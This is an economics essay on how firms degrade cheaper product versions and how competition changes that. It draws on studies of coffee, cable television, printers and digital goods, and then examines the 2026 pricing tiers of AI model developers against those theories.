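A few studies have compared the qualities that firms sell with the efficient ones. In *Nonlinear pricing in an oligopoly market*, McManus (2007) examined coffee shops near the University of Virginia, where larger drinks cost less per ounce. McManus estimated how much customers valued an extra ounce of each drink and compared that with the shop's cost of providing it.

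According to a summary of *Consumer benefits differ for changing product sizes in a specialty coffee market* (2008), the largest and most expensive espresso drinks were close to the efficient size, while the other drinks were generally too small. Mussa and Rosen predicted this pattern for a monopolist, but these coffee shops had competitors. The evidence comes from one local market, and drink size is only loosely comparable to the quality of a more complex product.

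Using 1995 data from 1,042 local markets, Crawford and Shum estimated that cable companies had degraded their lower bundles. Satellite companies then had only 3.4% of the national market for multichannel television, so most cable companies had a near-monopoly. In markets with two bundles, the cheaper one fell short by a little less than the combined value of seven popular channels, including CNN and Discovery.

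These estimates don't test whether the best bundle had the efficient quality, because Crawford and Shum assumed that it did and used that assumption to calculate how far the others fell short. They also caution that the size of the shortfall is quite sensitive to how fast they assume costs rise with quality.

### A rival with a better product

By the early 2000s satellite companies were serious competitors to cable and typically offered more channels. A rival like this can reverse the usual distortion, as Champsaur and Rochet also showed.

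Suppose again that there are casual and keen buyers, in equal numbers, and that a satellite company sells quality 2 for 1.55. The keen buyer would gain 0.45 from satellite, while the casual buyer would not want it at that price. To keep the keen buyer, the cable company must match that gain, which it could do by selling the efficient quality of 1 for 0.55. But the casual buyer would value that version at 0.6 and gain 0.05 from it, so the cable company would have to leave the casual buyer a gain of 0.05 on the basic version too.

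The cable company earns more by raising the quality of its best version to 1.125 and charging 0.675. The keen buyer is just as satisfied as before, but the casual buyer no longer gains by choosing that version. The company loses about 0.008 on the keen buyer, because the extra quality costs more than it is worth, and earns 0.05 more from the casual buyer.

A monopolist degrades its cheap version to stop keen buyers from trading down to it. Here the company has had to cut the price of its best version, so it makes that version too good in order to keep casual buyers from trading up.

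Crawford and colleagues looked for such effects in almost 12,000 annual observations of local cable systems between 1997 and 2006. They measured a bundle's quality by its number of channels, giving more weight to channels that cost cable companies more. They used prices and market shares to estimate what customers wanted and what the bundles cost to supply, then calculated what a planner maximising total surplus would have offered.

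The planner would have cut quality and price most for the best bundle and least for the cheapest. Cable companies offered too much quality in 95% of cases where they sold three bundles and in 85% where they sold two, but in only about 20% where they sold one. At the prices companies actually charged, however, the planner would have added some quality, so the problem was the combination of large bundles and high prices.

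In one typical market, Evansville in Illinois, the best cable bundle was roughly 80% better than the one the planner would have chosen. When Crawford and colleagues removed the satellite company from their calculations, the best bundle fell to exactly the planner's level, as Mussa and Rosen's theory predicts.

A simpler comparison that does not depend on the model of buyers and costs supports the same conclusion. In markets with three cable bundles, the bundles were better two or more years after satellite companies began to carry local channels, and the best bundle improved most. The other comparisons were less precise.

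Chu, who also studied the arrival of satellite television, found that head-to-head competition led the firms to cluster their products towards the high end. Customers who cared little about quality may have ended up worse off.

The cable companies had an advantage that firms in other markets may lack. Satellite companies set their prices and channels nationally, so they were very unlikely to respond when one of about 11,000 local cable systems changed its prices or channels. A cable company could therefore copy a more expensive product without starting a price war. In the earlier example, the leader and follower do respond to each other, and the follower loses by catching up.

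### Who gains from weak competition

In *IneQuality*, Bornstein and Peter (2026) study how firms' control over quality affects rich and poor households across the American economy. In their model, firms with strong brands degrade their cheap products to keep richer customers from choosing them. They also charge more for those products and less for their premium ones. Firms with weaker brands cannot do this profitably, because their customers would leave.

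Bornstein and Peter fit the model to American data for 2022 on household spending and industry concentration. Compared with an efficient economy, market power lowers the welfare of low-income households by 4.8% and raises that of high-income households by 2.0%. If firms could sell to the two groups separately, each group would lose 0.3%. Most of the harm to poorer households therefore comes from firms redesigning their products rather than from the ordinary effect of high prices.

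In this model, cheap products are 3% to 8% worse than the efficient level, with the largest shortfalls at the strongest brands. Premium products are 2.2% better than efficient. This is an unintended effect of firms using less labour on cheap products, which makes quality cheaper to produce elsewhere.

These percentages come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how people choose between brands. Buyers in the model have brand preferences, as they do in Rochet and Stole's work, yet strong firms still degrade their cheap versions. The difference is that richer buyers would pay more to get their favourite brand. A strong firm therefore wants a larger margin on its premium product, and it degrades the cheap version to keep richer buyers from trading down. Whether competition removes degradation depends partly on whether the customers who value quality most would also pay most to stay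 with their supplier.

Bornstein and Peter tested one of the theory's predictions on purchases in 869 grocery categories between 2007 and 2020. In the typical category, the largest firm's market share was about 4% higher among high-income households than among low-income ones. The gap was about 10% in markets one standard deviation more concentrated. This pattern matches the prediction, but the test covers who buys from dominant firms and does not measure whether those firms' cheap products are worse than they should be.

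### Where the evidence disagrees about the best version

Most of the studies find that firms with market power make their cheaper versions too low in quality, though the later cable study is the exception. The studies disagree more about the top version.

| Study | Competition | Best version | Cheaper versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McManus, coffee | Other local shops | Close to efficient | Generally too small |
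| Crawford and Shum, cable, 1995 | Very little | Efficient by assumption | At least 11% to 45% too poor |
| Crawford and colleagues, cable, 1997–2006 | Satellite, with larger bundles | Planner would cut quality by 55% | Planner would cut quality by 23% to 37% |
| Bornstein and Peter, US economy | Many firms, a few dominant | 2.2% too good | 3% to 8% too poor |

Only McManus and the later cable study estimated the quality of the best version from data on a particular market. Their results can both be right, because the coffee shops competed with other coffee shops, while the cable companies faced a rival with a bigger product and a fixed national price.

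The developer of the most capable AI model on sale has rivals at or below its own level, so the example of the leader and the follower is a better guide to its choices than cable television. The cable evidence is more relevant to a developer that is slightly behind and trying to keep customers from moving up to the leader. However, AI developers can change their prices in response to one another much more easily than the satellite companies did.

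In all these markets, anyone who pays can buy the best version. Competition changes how good that version is, what it costs and how many people choose it, but sellers do not check who is buying.

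## What if the best version is expensive to build but free to copy and degrade?

In most of the examples so far, a better version costs more to supply to each customer. Software is different, because once a company has paid to develop its best version, giving some customers a worse one saves nothing. A monopolist may still do it to charge keen buyers more for the best one. Competition makes this less profitable and gets the best version to more customers, but it also weakens the incentive to build a good one.

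### Paying to make a product worse

In 1990 IBM began selling a cheaper version of its laser printer that was 50% slower. *PC Magazine* found that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips, which IBM had put in the cheaper one to slow it down. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) retells the story from Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996), the article that introduced the idea of deliberately degrading a product to economics.

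An example with invented numbers shows why a company might do this. Suppose an office would pay $1,000 for a fast printer and $500 for a slow one, while a home user would pay $450 for the fast one and $400 for the slow one. The fast printer costs $200 to make and the slow one $220, because of the extra chips. There is one home user for every office.

If the company sells only the fast printer, it does best to charge $1,000 and ignore the home user, for a profit of $800. If it adds the slow printer at $400, the office could gain $100 by buying that one, so the company must cut the fast printer's price to $900. Its profit still rises to $880, because it now earns $180 from the home user. The office is $100 better off and the home user breaks even. If home users differed slightly in how much they valued the slow printer, those who valued it at more than $400 would gain too. Deneckere and McAfee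 showed that the seller and every type of buyer can benefit from adding a degraded version.

With three home users for every office, the same slow printer does harm. If the company sold only the fast printer, it would sell it to everyone at $450 and earn $1,000. It earns $1,240 by charging offices $900 for the fast printer and selling home users the slow one. The office pays twice as much, the home users get a worse printer, and the combined gain to buyers and seller falls from $1,550 to $1,340. So a degraded version helps buyers if the seller would otherwise have ignored the low end of the market, but hurts them if it would have sold everyone the full product.

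McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when degrading pays if both versions cost the same amount, c, to make. A buyer values the full version at v and the damaged one at λ(v). Degrading is profitable if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price a monopolist would charge for the full version alone. In other words, the damage must destroy a larger share of the value for keen buyers than for casual ones. Ignoring the cost of the chips, the slow printer keeps 80% of this value for the home user and 38% for the office.

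Some real cases probably fail this test. Sony sold recordable MiniDiscs in 60-minute and 74-minute versions that differed only in software instructions blocking part of the shorter disc. McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, doubts that this was profitable, since most customers would value a disc roughly in proportion to its length. Damaging a product is most profitable when it removes only what keen customers want. Sharp, for example, sold a cheaper DVD player in the United States with a plastic cover on the remote control that hid the button for European discs, a feature that mattered mainly to people who travelled.

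Slow delivery can work the same way. In March 2006 McAfee sent a pair of FedEx packages from Pasadena to each of four addresses, one by next-day service and one by second-day service. FedEx held three of the four second-day packages in Los Angeles for a day and then moved them as fast as the next-day packages. Four pairs are too few to show that this was company policy, but holding a package for a day does not look like a cheaper way to transport it.

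Under perfect competition, degraded versions would disappear. If a degraded version costs as much to supply as the full product, a rival can offer the full product at the same price. But this reasoning assumes the product already exists, and someone first has to pay to develop it.

### Why it is efficient to give everyone the best version

In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, a firm also chooses the best quality to build, and its development cost depends only on that quality. It can then make any number of copies, and degrade any of them, at no extra cost.

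If the best version is free to copy, giving any buyer a worse one is wasteful, because that buyer loses value and nobody saves money. The efficient outcome is a single version for everyone, improved until a further improvement would cost as much as it is worth to all buyers together. This differs from Mussa and Rosen's theory, in which giving everyone the best version is wasteful.

In their main example, types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a buyer of type θ values quality q at

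√q + θq

and developing quality q costs q²/2, with all totals expressed per buyer. The first term is the same for everyone and grows more and more slowly. Dall'Ara and Sartori interpret it as the value of basic tasks, which any decent version can handle. The second term is the value of advanced tasks, which matter much more to some buyers than to others.

At quality q, a small improvement is worth 1/(2√q) + θ per unit of quality to a buyer of type θ, and 1/(2√q) + 1/2 on average across buyers. It costs q per unit of quality to build. The average value and the cost are equal at q = 1, so the efficient choice is to build quality 1 and give it to everyone, for a total surplus of 1.

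### What the monopolist builds, and who gets it

The monopolist can treat each small improvement in quality as a separate product with its own price. At quality 0.25, an improvement is worth between 1 and 2 per unit, depending on the buyer, and the monopolist maximizes profit by charging 1 and selling it to everyone. Even the least keen buyers value all improvements up to that point enough to make including them profitable.

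Above a quality of 0.25, the monopolist earns more by raising the price of each further improvement and letting the least keen buyers go without it. At a quality of 0.65, it charges 0.81 per unit of improvement and 81% of buyers pay. That brings in 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.65, which only covers the cost of the improvement, so the monopolist stops there. This is too early, because the average buyer values a further improvement at 1.12 per unit, but the monopolist cannot collect all of that value.

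The resulting menu runs from quality 0.25 at a price of 0.50 to quality 0.65 at a price of 0.86. Every buyer gets some version. The 81% willing to pay the most get the best one, and the other 19% get copies degraded by different amounts.

Unlike in Mussa and Rosen's theory, even the buyer who values quality most gets less than the efficient quality, but most buyers get the best version that exists. The monopolist also has no reason to keep that version in-house, because it has already paid to build it and an extra copy costs nothing.

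Cheaper development improves the top of the range but not the bottom. If development cost a quarter as much, the monopolist would build quality 1.87 instead of 0.65, but only 68% of buyers would get it undegraded. The 19% who were already getting degraded copies would get the same qualities at the same prices as before. The seller chose those versions to protect what it earns from keener buyers, and a better top version gives it no reason to change them. In this model, cheaper development doesn't explain why a company's cheap versions would steadily improve along with its best one, so that pattern may have another cause, such as a rival.

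The number of versions depends on what we assume buyers want. Without the √q term, Hermalin and Katz's result would apply, and the monopolist would sell a single version to the keener half of buyers and nothing to the rest. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) gives an intuition for why. If buyers value quality in strict proportion, offering half the quality at about half the price affects revenue in the same way as randomly raising or lowering the price of the full version a little. That cannot increase revenue if the seller has already chosen the best price.

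They also prove that the result is specific to products with one dimension of quality. When buyers care about two or more features and differ in which they prefer, the most profitable menu almost always contains infinitely many versions, unless adding versions is costly. Lahr and colleagues point to Amazon's cloud computing service, which offered one type of rented computer in 2006 and now lists 1,366 in a single region. But those types use different amounts of hardware, so differences in cost must explain some of the variety.

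### Two firms investing against each other

Dall'Ara and Sartori then let several identical firms compete. Each firm first chooses how good a product to develop and pays for it. The firms set their prices after seeing what the others have built. Buyers have no favourite brand.

Suppose one firm has built quality 0.48 and another 0.29. Both can supply every quality up to 0.29 at no cost, so they undercut each other until those versions are free. Only the leader can supply anything better, so it earns all the revenue. It charges 0.17 for its best version, compared with 0.86 for the monopolist's. About 4% of buyers take the free version, another 10% buy something in between, and the rest buy the best.

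The firm in second place earns nothing and has wasted its development budget. It would have built nothing if it had known it would lose, and the monopolist's quality of 0.65 if it had known that nobody else would invest. When two firms are both active, neither can be predictable, so in equilibrium each chooses its quality at random between 0 and 0.65. Real firms do not set their research budgets at random, but this reasonably represents rivals who cannot foresee each other's spending.

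At quality 0.25, a further improvement costs 0.25 per unit and brings in 1 per unit, but only if the firm ends up ahead of its rival. The firm is therefore willing to continue only if there is at least a 25% chance that its rival has already stopped. At quality 0.5, the improvement costs 0.5 and brings in 0.73, so the chance has to be at least 69%. In general, with two active firms, the probability that a firm builds quality q or less is the marginal cost of development at q divided by the marginal revenue a monopolist would earn there.

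With these odds, the better of the two products has an average quality of 0.48, and the worse one, which becomes free, averages 0.29.

| | Best quality built | Buyers who get it | Buyers' gain | Firms' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 1.00 | 100% | depends on price | depends on price | 1.00 |
| Monopoly | 0.65 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Two active firms (averages) | 0.48 | 87% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

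Competition widens access to the best version only slightly, from 81% to 87% of buyers, and makes that version about a quarter worse. Its main effect is on price. Buyers as a group gain more than twice as much as under monopoly. The keenest buyer gains 1.00 when competing firms offer products of quality 0.48 and 0.29, compared with 0.61 from the monopolist's better but much more expensive product.

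Total surplus is still lower than under monopoly, because the best product is worse and both firms pay for development. *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods* (Sartori 2018), an earlier version of the model, describes the money spent on the inferior product as pure waste, since the leader could have supplied the same quality at no extra cost. In the example, this waste is about 30% of the two firms' spending. Monopoly is therefore preferable here if profits count as much as buyers' gains, though competition is better for buyers.

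Free versions of digital products are common. Sartori notes that the free OpenOffice appeared in 2002, 12 years after Microsoft sold its first Office package, and suggests that growing competition may have been the reason. Companies may also give products away to earn advertising revenue or to sell something else later, so the existence of free software only weakly supports the model.

### How much depends on the rules of the game

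The same game has another equilibrium in which only one firm invests. It builds a model of quality 0.65 and charges monopoly prices, although others are free to enter. If a rival built a model of quality 0.75, competition would make every version up to 0.65 free. The rival would earn only about 0.06 in revenue after spending 0.28 on development, so it stays out. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a market will reach, and free entry alone therefore does not guarantee low prices or wide access.

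Adding more active firms does not bring the market closer to the efficient outcome. With three firms, the best quality averages 0.45 and the free one 0.26. Each firm is less likely to win, so it invests more cautiously. Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that once two firms are active, adding more never raises total surplus. Since the firms earn nothing, buyers don't gain from the extra firms.

The second-best quality sells for a price of zero only because the leader can copy it. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, the follower could charge for its product because the leader left the bottom of the market alone. A firm that can degrade its product instantly and at no cost cannot credibly promise to stay out of that part of the market. If firms could commit in advance to separate parts of the quality range, as in Champsaur and Rochet's model, both would make a profit. Brand loyalty would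 also let the second firm charge something.

It also matters that firms in this model set prices after seeing what everyone has built, because a newcomer then has to expect a price war. This order fits AI fairly well, since developers train a model first and can change its price at any time afterwards. But the firms compete only once, while AI developers build new models continually. Dall'Ara and Sartori leave a model of repeated innovation to future work. If innovation were repeated, a firm that came second could still learn something useful for its next attempt, which would make its spending less wasteful than the one-round model implies.

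Even within the model, whether competition is better than monopoly depends on development costs. If development costs four times as much as in the main example, the monopolist builds only quality 0.25 and sells it undegraded to everyone, so competition cannot improve access. With two active firms, the best quality falls to 0.19 on average, and total surplus drops from 0.50 to 0.42, though buyers still gain from lower prices.

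At the other extreme, suppose quality costs almost nothing to develop up to a technical ceiling and is prohibitively expensive beyond it, and that each buyer's willingness to pay is proportional to quality. A monopolist builds up to the ceiling but sells only to the half of buyers who value quality most. Two competing firms both build nearly up to the ceiling, and everyone gets the product free. Total surplus is a third higher than under monopoly. Neither extreme describes AI developers well, because they sell several versions and keep improving the best one.

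### Banning degraded versions

A regulator might forbid a monopolist from selling degraded copies. In the main example, the monopolist then builds quality 0.63 instead of 0.65 and sells it to everyone at a price of 0.79, down from 0.86. Every buyer is better off, total surplus rises from 0.88 to 0.91, and the monopolist loses only 1% of its profit.

Dall'Ara and Sartori show that such a ban makes the best version worse whenever it has any effect. A seller with several versions can charge keen buyers for an improvement without losing the others, but a seller with only one version has to set a single price, so it earns less from improving the product.

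The ban can also leave some buyers with nothing. If development cost a quarter as much, the ban would lead a monopolist to lower its top quality from 1.87 to 1.75 and sell it to 88% of buyers instead of 68%. The other 12%, who would all have bought a cheaper version without the ban, would get nothing. Total surplus would rise by only about 0.5%. As with the damaged printers, banning the cheaper version helps only those buyers to whom the seller would rather sell the full product than nothing.

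For AI, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a degraded version. A company may sell a weaker model to separate casual buyers from keen ones, or because it is cheaper to run.

### AI models also cost money to run

Training an AI model is a development cost of the kind Dall'Ara and Sartori describe. But every answer also uses computing power, and a more capable model often uses more of it. Lahr and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the cost of cloud computing rises at least in proportion to the value it delivers.

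Dall'Ara and Sartori's appendix allows for a cost of serving each buyer. Suppose that in the example each unit of quality costs 1 per buyer to supply, on top of the same development cost. It is now efficient to build only quality 0.35 and to give the least keen 16% of buyers slightly worse versions, down to 0.25. A monopolist builds 0.25, sells it undegraded to half of buyers, and sells the rest degraded versions, down to 0.06.

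When models cost money to run, some buyers should get a lesser version, as in Mussa and Rosen's theory. A cheap tier is therefore not in itself evidence of market power.

How a developer makes its lower tier can suggest why the tier exists. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a paper on auditing AI services, providers often keep several variants of the same model family that differ in capacity, training data or optimisation. A smaller variant that needs less computing power saves the provider money on every answer, whereas IBM's slower printer brought IBM no such saving. Blocking some of a large model's answers, as Anthropic does with Fable, saves little or nothing when the same model still handles most requests.

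Running costs also give providers a reason to deceive customers. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* warns that a provider could quietly answer a request with a cheaper model while billing for the better one. The theory of screening doesn't cover this temptation, and in every economic model discussed so far, buyers knowingly choose the version they get. A customer of an AI service cannot inspect the model behind an answer, so an auditor would have to judge the model from its behaviour, for example by setting it problems that only the better model can usually solve.

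## Do the prices of AI models fit these theories?

AI developers' published prices fit parts of the theory. Developers offer menus that sort customers by how good a model they want, how much they use it and how long they can wait. But Anthropic charges vetted customers nothing extra for the version with looser safeguards, while a seller restricting that version to raise revenue would charge more for it.

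### What the models cost in late 2026

Developers sell access mainly by subscription, which buys a month of use up to some limit, and by the token, which is how companies that build software on a model usually pay. The table shows prices at the start of December 2026 and gives the month for any older price. The token prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud. The older subscription prices come from Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) for OpenAI's plans, CloudZero for Google's, and Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026) for Anthropic's.

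An open-weight model has no single price, because any company can host it and charge what it likes. The table gives a small version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 as an example, at the price that *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) reported in March.

| Developer | Version | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Go and Plus (September) | $0, $8 and $20 a month |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Pro, three plans | $100, $200 and $500 a month |
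| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and largest Max plan (March) | $0, $20 and $200 a month |
| Google | AI Plus to AI Ultra (September) | $7.99 to $99.99 a month |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | $8 in / $40 out per million tokens |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2, vetted customers only | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
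| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, vetted customers only | $20 / $100 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Open weights | Qwen 3.5-35B (March) | $0.10 in |

Anthropic's cheaper plans differ in the models they include, and its most expensive ones differ mainly in how much use they allow. Free users get the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet. Pro adds Opus, the model just below Fable. Pro subscribers can also use Fable, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that they pay separately for what they use. Max and Ultra include Fable, though it can take up only half of the weekly allowance. Ultra has the same models as Max and allows twice as much use per week.

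OpenAI's plans follow a similar pattern. In September, the Free and Go plans both ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three versions, and Plus was the cheapest plan to include Sol, a better version. The three Pro plans include the best models and differ in speed and in how much use they allow, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast, the fastest service.

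Customers who pay by the token can also choose how long to wait. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast, rising to six times in March 2027, and takes 40% off requests that can wait up to eight hours. A million input tokens cost $24 with Ultrafast and $4.80 with the delay, for the same model. This looks like FedEx holding back its second-day packages, but the delay may really save money, since a developer can run delayed requests when its computers would otherwise be idle.

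### How one number can describe a buyer with many tasks

One customer may use an AI model to write code, translate contracts and answer complaints, and value each of these uses differently. Mussa and Rosen's theory describes each buyer with a single number, so it may not apply to such a customer. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025, revised March 2026) shows when the theory does apply.

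In the model, each buyer has many tasks and places a value on doing each one well. Using more tokens on a task improves the result, but each additional token helps less than the last. The seller can see how many tokens a buyer purchases but not what the buyer uses them for.

Suppose the quality of a result equals the square root of the tokens spent on it. A law firm has one task, which it values at 5 per unit of quality, while an advertising agency has two, which it values at 3 and 4. With 100 tokens, the law firm gets 5 × √100 = 50. The agency does best by spending 36 tokens on its first task and 64 on its second, which gives it 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The two customers would also agree on the value of any other number of tokens, so the seller can treat them as the same type of buyer, with an index of 5. For the agency, that index is √(3² + 4²).

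More generally, suppose that *x* tokens produce a result of quality x^σ, where σ is between 0 and 1, and that the buyer values task *i* at wᵢ. The buyer's index is then

θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ)

where the integral adds up all the buyer's tasks. The buyer values the whole package at θQ. Q is a measure of overall quality that combines the tokens the model reads, the tokens it writes and any used for fine-tuning, which means training the model further for that customer. This is Mussa and Rosen's formula again, so a monopolist gives the keenest buyer the efficient amount and everyone else too little.

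### A budget that customers spend at cost

Bergemann and colleagues find that the seller's best contract is a committed budget. The customer pays a fixed sum in advance for a smaller amount of credit, then spends that credit on any kind of token at the seller's cost.

The earlier example of a monopolist facing buyers spread evenly between 0 and 1 shows how this works. If quality grows with the square root of tokens, twice the quality takes four times the tokens, which matches the cost function in that example. Counting its units as thousands of dollars, the monopolist would offer these budgets:

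| Buyer's index θ | Customer pays | Credit, at the seller's cost | Paid per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $110 | $20 | $5.50 |
| 0.8 | $390 | $180 | $2.17 |
| 1.0 | $750 | $500 | $1.50 |

The seller makes all its profit on the gap between the payment and the credit. If it marked up some kinds of token instead, customers would avoid those tokens even where they were the cheapest way to get a good result. That would waste value the seller could have collected through the payment.

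According to slides for *The Economics of Large Language Models*, a 2025 talk by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, no other contract can beat a menu of budgets if a buyer's index is independent of which tasks matter most to that buyer. But if the keenest buyers were mostly programmers, for instance, an AI developer might earn more by pricing coding differently from other work.

Anthropic's subscriptions look much like these budgets. Each buys an allowance that customers can spread over their tasks as they like, and better models use it up faster. In March, the largest Max plan offered 20 times as much use as Pro for 10 times the price, a volume discount of the kind the theory predicts. But in the simplest version of the theory, a small budget should buy the same models as a large one, and customers should be able to divide it freely among those models. Anthropic departs from this by leaving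 Fable out of the Pro allowance and capping it at half of the Max allowance. A shortage of computing power could explain both restrictions.

Token prices are harder to interpret. Developers list the same rate per token for small and large customers and charge no upfront fee. Toulouse School of Economics, summarizing Smolin's work, takes this as a sign that developers are putting growth before short-term profit, because the efficient price of a token is also the same for everyone. However, a constant price is efficient only if it equals the cost of supply, which developers do not publish. They may also avoid listing volume discounts because a reseller could buy in bulk and undercut them. Anthropic offers incentives for committed spending to companies that buy through its sales staff, so some large customers do get better terms.

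Bergemann and colleagues say that each element of their theory corresponds directly to something AI companies do. The match is real, but the theory allows for prepaid budgets, minimum spending commitments and constant token prices, so almost any price list would fit it.

### What a cheap open-weight rival changes

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a leading developer that competes with an open-weight model. Many companies host the open model, so its price falls to the cost of running it. The open model is cheaper to run than the leader's but, in the case they solve, does not benefit from fine-tuning. Customers can use both models for different tasks.

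Buyers with a low index then use only the open model, while those with a high index use only the leader's model. The high-index buyers buy as much of it as they would without the rival, but pay less because they now have a better alternative.

The leader's offer changes most for mid-range users. A customer who reaches the limit of the leader's plan can do the rest of their work on the open model, so they are willing to pay less for the plan. The leader therefore raises the limit until topping up with the open model is no longer worthwhile. The Toulouse School of Economics advises developers facing an open rival to lower their prices for mid-range users.

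On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of Sol, then its best version. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. The cut to Terra fits the theory, but the largest cut was to Luna, the bottom tier, and in the theory a leader gives up those customers to the open rival. Dall'Ara and Sartori's model fits the Luna cut better, because its leader matches the price of anything a competitor can also supply.

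OpenAI soon cut the price of its best version, Sol, from $5 and $30 per million tokens to $4 and $20. The cut was a promotion introduced on August 21, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

### Can anyone who pays buy the best model?

Under both monopoly and competition, the best version should be on sale to anyone willing to pay for it. Testing this fully would require a list of the models developers have built, including those they use only in-house, but the public record covers only the models they have released.

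The prediction holds for the models on open sale. Anyone can pay by the token to use Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and even subscribers to Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can use Fable if they pay extra.

In the standard theory, a seller has no reason to turn away a customer who would pay more than it costs to serve them. This prediction fails for the versions with fewer safeguards. It also failed more broadly in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of security partners from April and sold the public no model of that class until it released Fable 5 in June. For those two months, a bank or a games studio could not buy Anthropic's best released model at any price.

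### Are cheaper tiers worse than their cost requires?

A cheap tier may be worse only because it costs less to run. To find out whether the developer has degraded it further, an economist would need the cost of running each version and an estimate of how much different customers would pay for an improvement, but developers publish neither the costs nor such estimates.

A developer could estimate demand for its models by experimenting with prices. Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues designed two tests for a seller with two versions of a product in *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025). One test changes the price of one version and measures how many customers switch to the other instead of leaving. If many switch, customers who would pay a lot for one version tend to value the other highly too.

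In the other test, the seller cuts both prices by the same amount, so the price of upgrading doesn't change. Any new customers were not quite willing to buy before. If they mostly choose the basic version, people who value the product less also care less about the upgrade, and offering a basic version can help the seller charge keen customers more. If the new customers care more about the upgrade than existing ones do, and nearly everyone agrees which version is better, the seller should offer only the better version.

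Ghili and colleagues ran these tests with an Asian airline that charged passengers for choosing a seat. They offered discounts of 30% and 60%, either to passengers who booked a seat early or to everyone. OpenAI's July price cuts slightly resembled the first test, since OpenAI lowered the prices of the cheaper versions and left Sol's unchanged. But it cut two prices at once and did not publish how its sales responded.

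Tiers based on usage raise another doubt, because heavy users are not necessarily the customers who would pay most. Ghili and colleagues cite a study of news subscribers that found a correlation of about −0.72 between willingness to pay and use, so heavier readers tended to be willing to pay less. If AI subscribers were similar, usage limits would be a poor way to identify the customers who would pay most.

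The limited evidence on AI models does not suggest that developers badly degrade the tier below the best. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak score on a coding test, at half the cost per task. A seller trying to stop its best customers from switching to a cheaper model would be unlikely to advertise this.

The performance gap between the newer models varies widely by task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, but that Opus was slightly ahead on one of two scores for office work. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday tasks. This evidence doesn't show what either model costs to run, so Opus could still be worse than it needs to be.

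### Have rivals improved the free tier?

In several of the economic models, competition leads a firm to improve its cheapest version. Testing this for AI would require a record of what free users could do with each developer's model over time, and a comparison market where no strong rival had appeared. No such market exists, because the same developers compete almost everywhere.

Free users have received newer models over time. In early 2026 OpenAI marketed the $8 Go plan as offering more use of GPT-5.2 Instant, its latest model at the time, than free users had. By the middle of the year OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.5 Instant for both the free and Go plans, and by September both had GPT-5.6 Luna. Rivalry would produce this pattern, but so would falling costs, because a model that costs little to run is cheaper to give away, with or without competitors. OpenAI cut Luna's token price by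 80% in July, and Yotta Labs (2026) report that its successor arrived in September at half the price of the version it replaced.

Free users can also get a newer model and still fall further behind the best one. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, double the previous flagship's list price, while free users had the cheapest version of the older generation. Competition may therefore have improved the free tier without narrowing the gap. The Go plan's advertising is another complication, because a developer that earns money from ads has a reason to improve a cheap plan even if no customer would leave for a rival.

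### Does the premium shrink as the lead does?

If customers can get nearly the same quality elsewhere, the leader should be able to charge only a little more than its rival. A proper test of this would measure the leader's advantage by what customers would pay for it. But benchmarks measure it in points, and a few points may be worth a lot to a chip designer and nothing to a travel agent.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their best public models, as one might expect of two close competitors. But the changes over time do not follow the prediction very well. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50, even though Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on one coding test and Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and cut the price by a fifth, even though the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on every test for which Anthropic gave scores for both. Fable 5.1 had trailed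 GPT-6 Astra on most of those tests. Anthropic may have been anticipating GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not in its comparison.

Token prices are also a poor measure of what a finished task costs. Long-running agents read the same material repeatedly, and developers charge much less for tokens that the model has already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Anthropic kept the base price at $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for already-processed tokens by 75%. OpenAI's equivalent charge fell from $1 to $0.40 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An OpenAI job with nine million already-processed tokens, one million new ones and 100,000 tokens of output would have become 35% cheaper, ignoring storage fees, although the headline price fell by only 20%.

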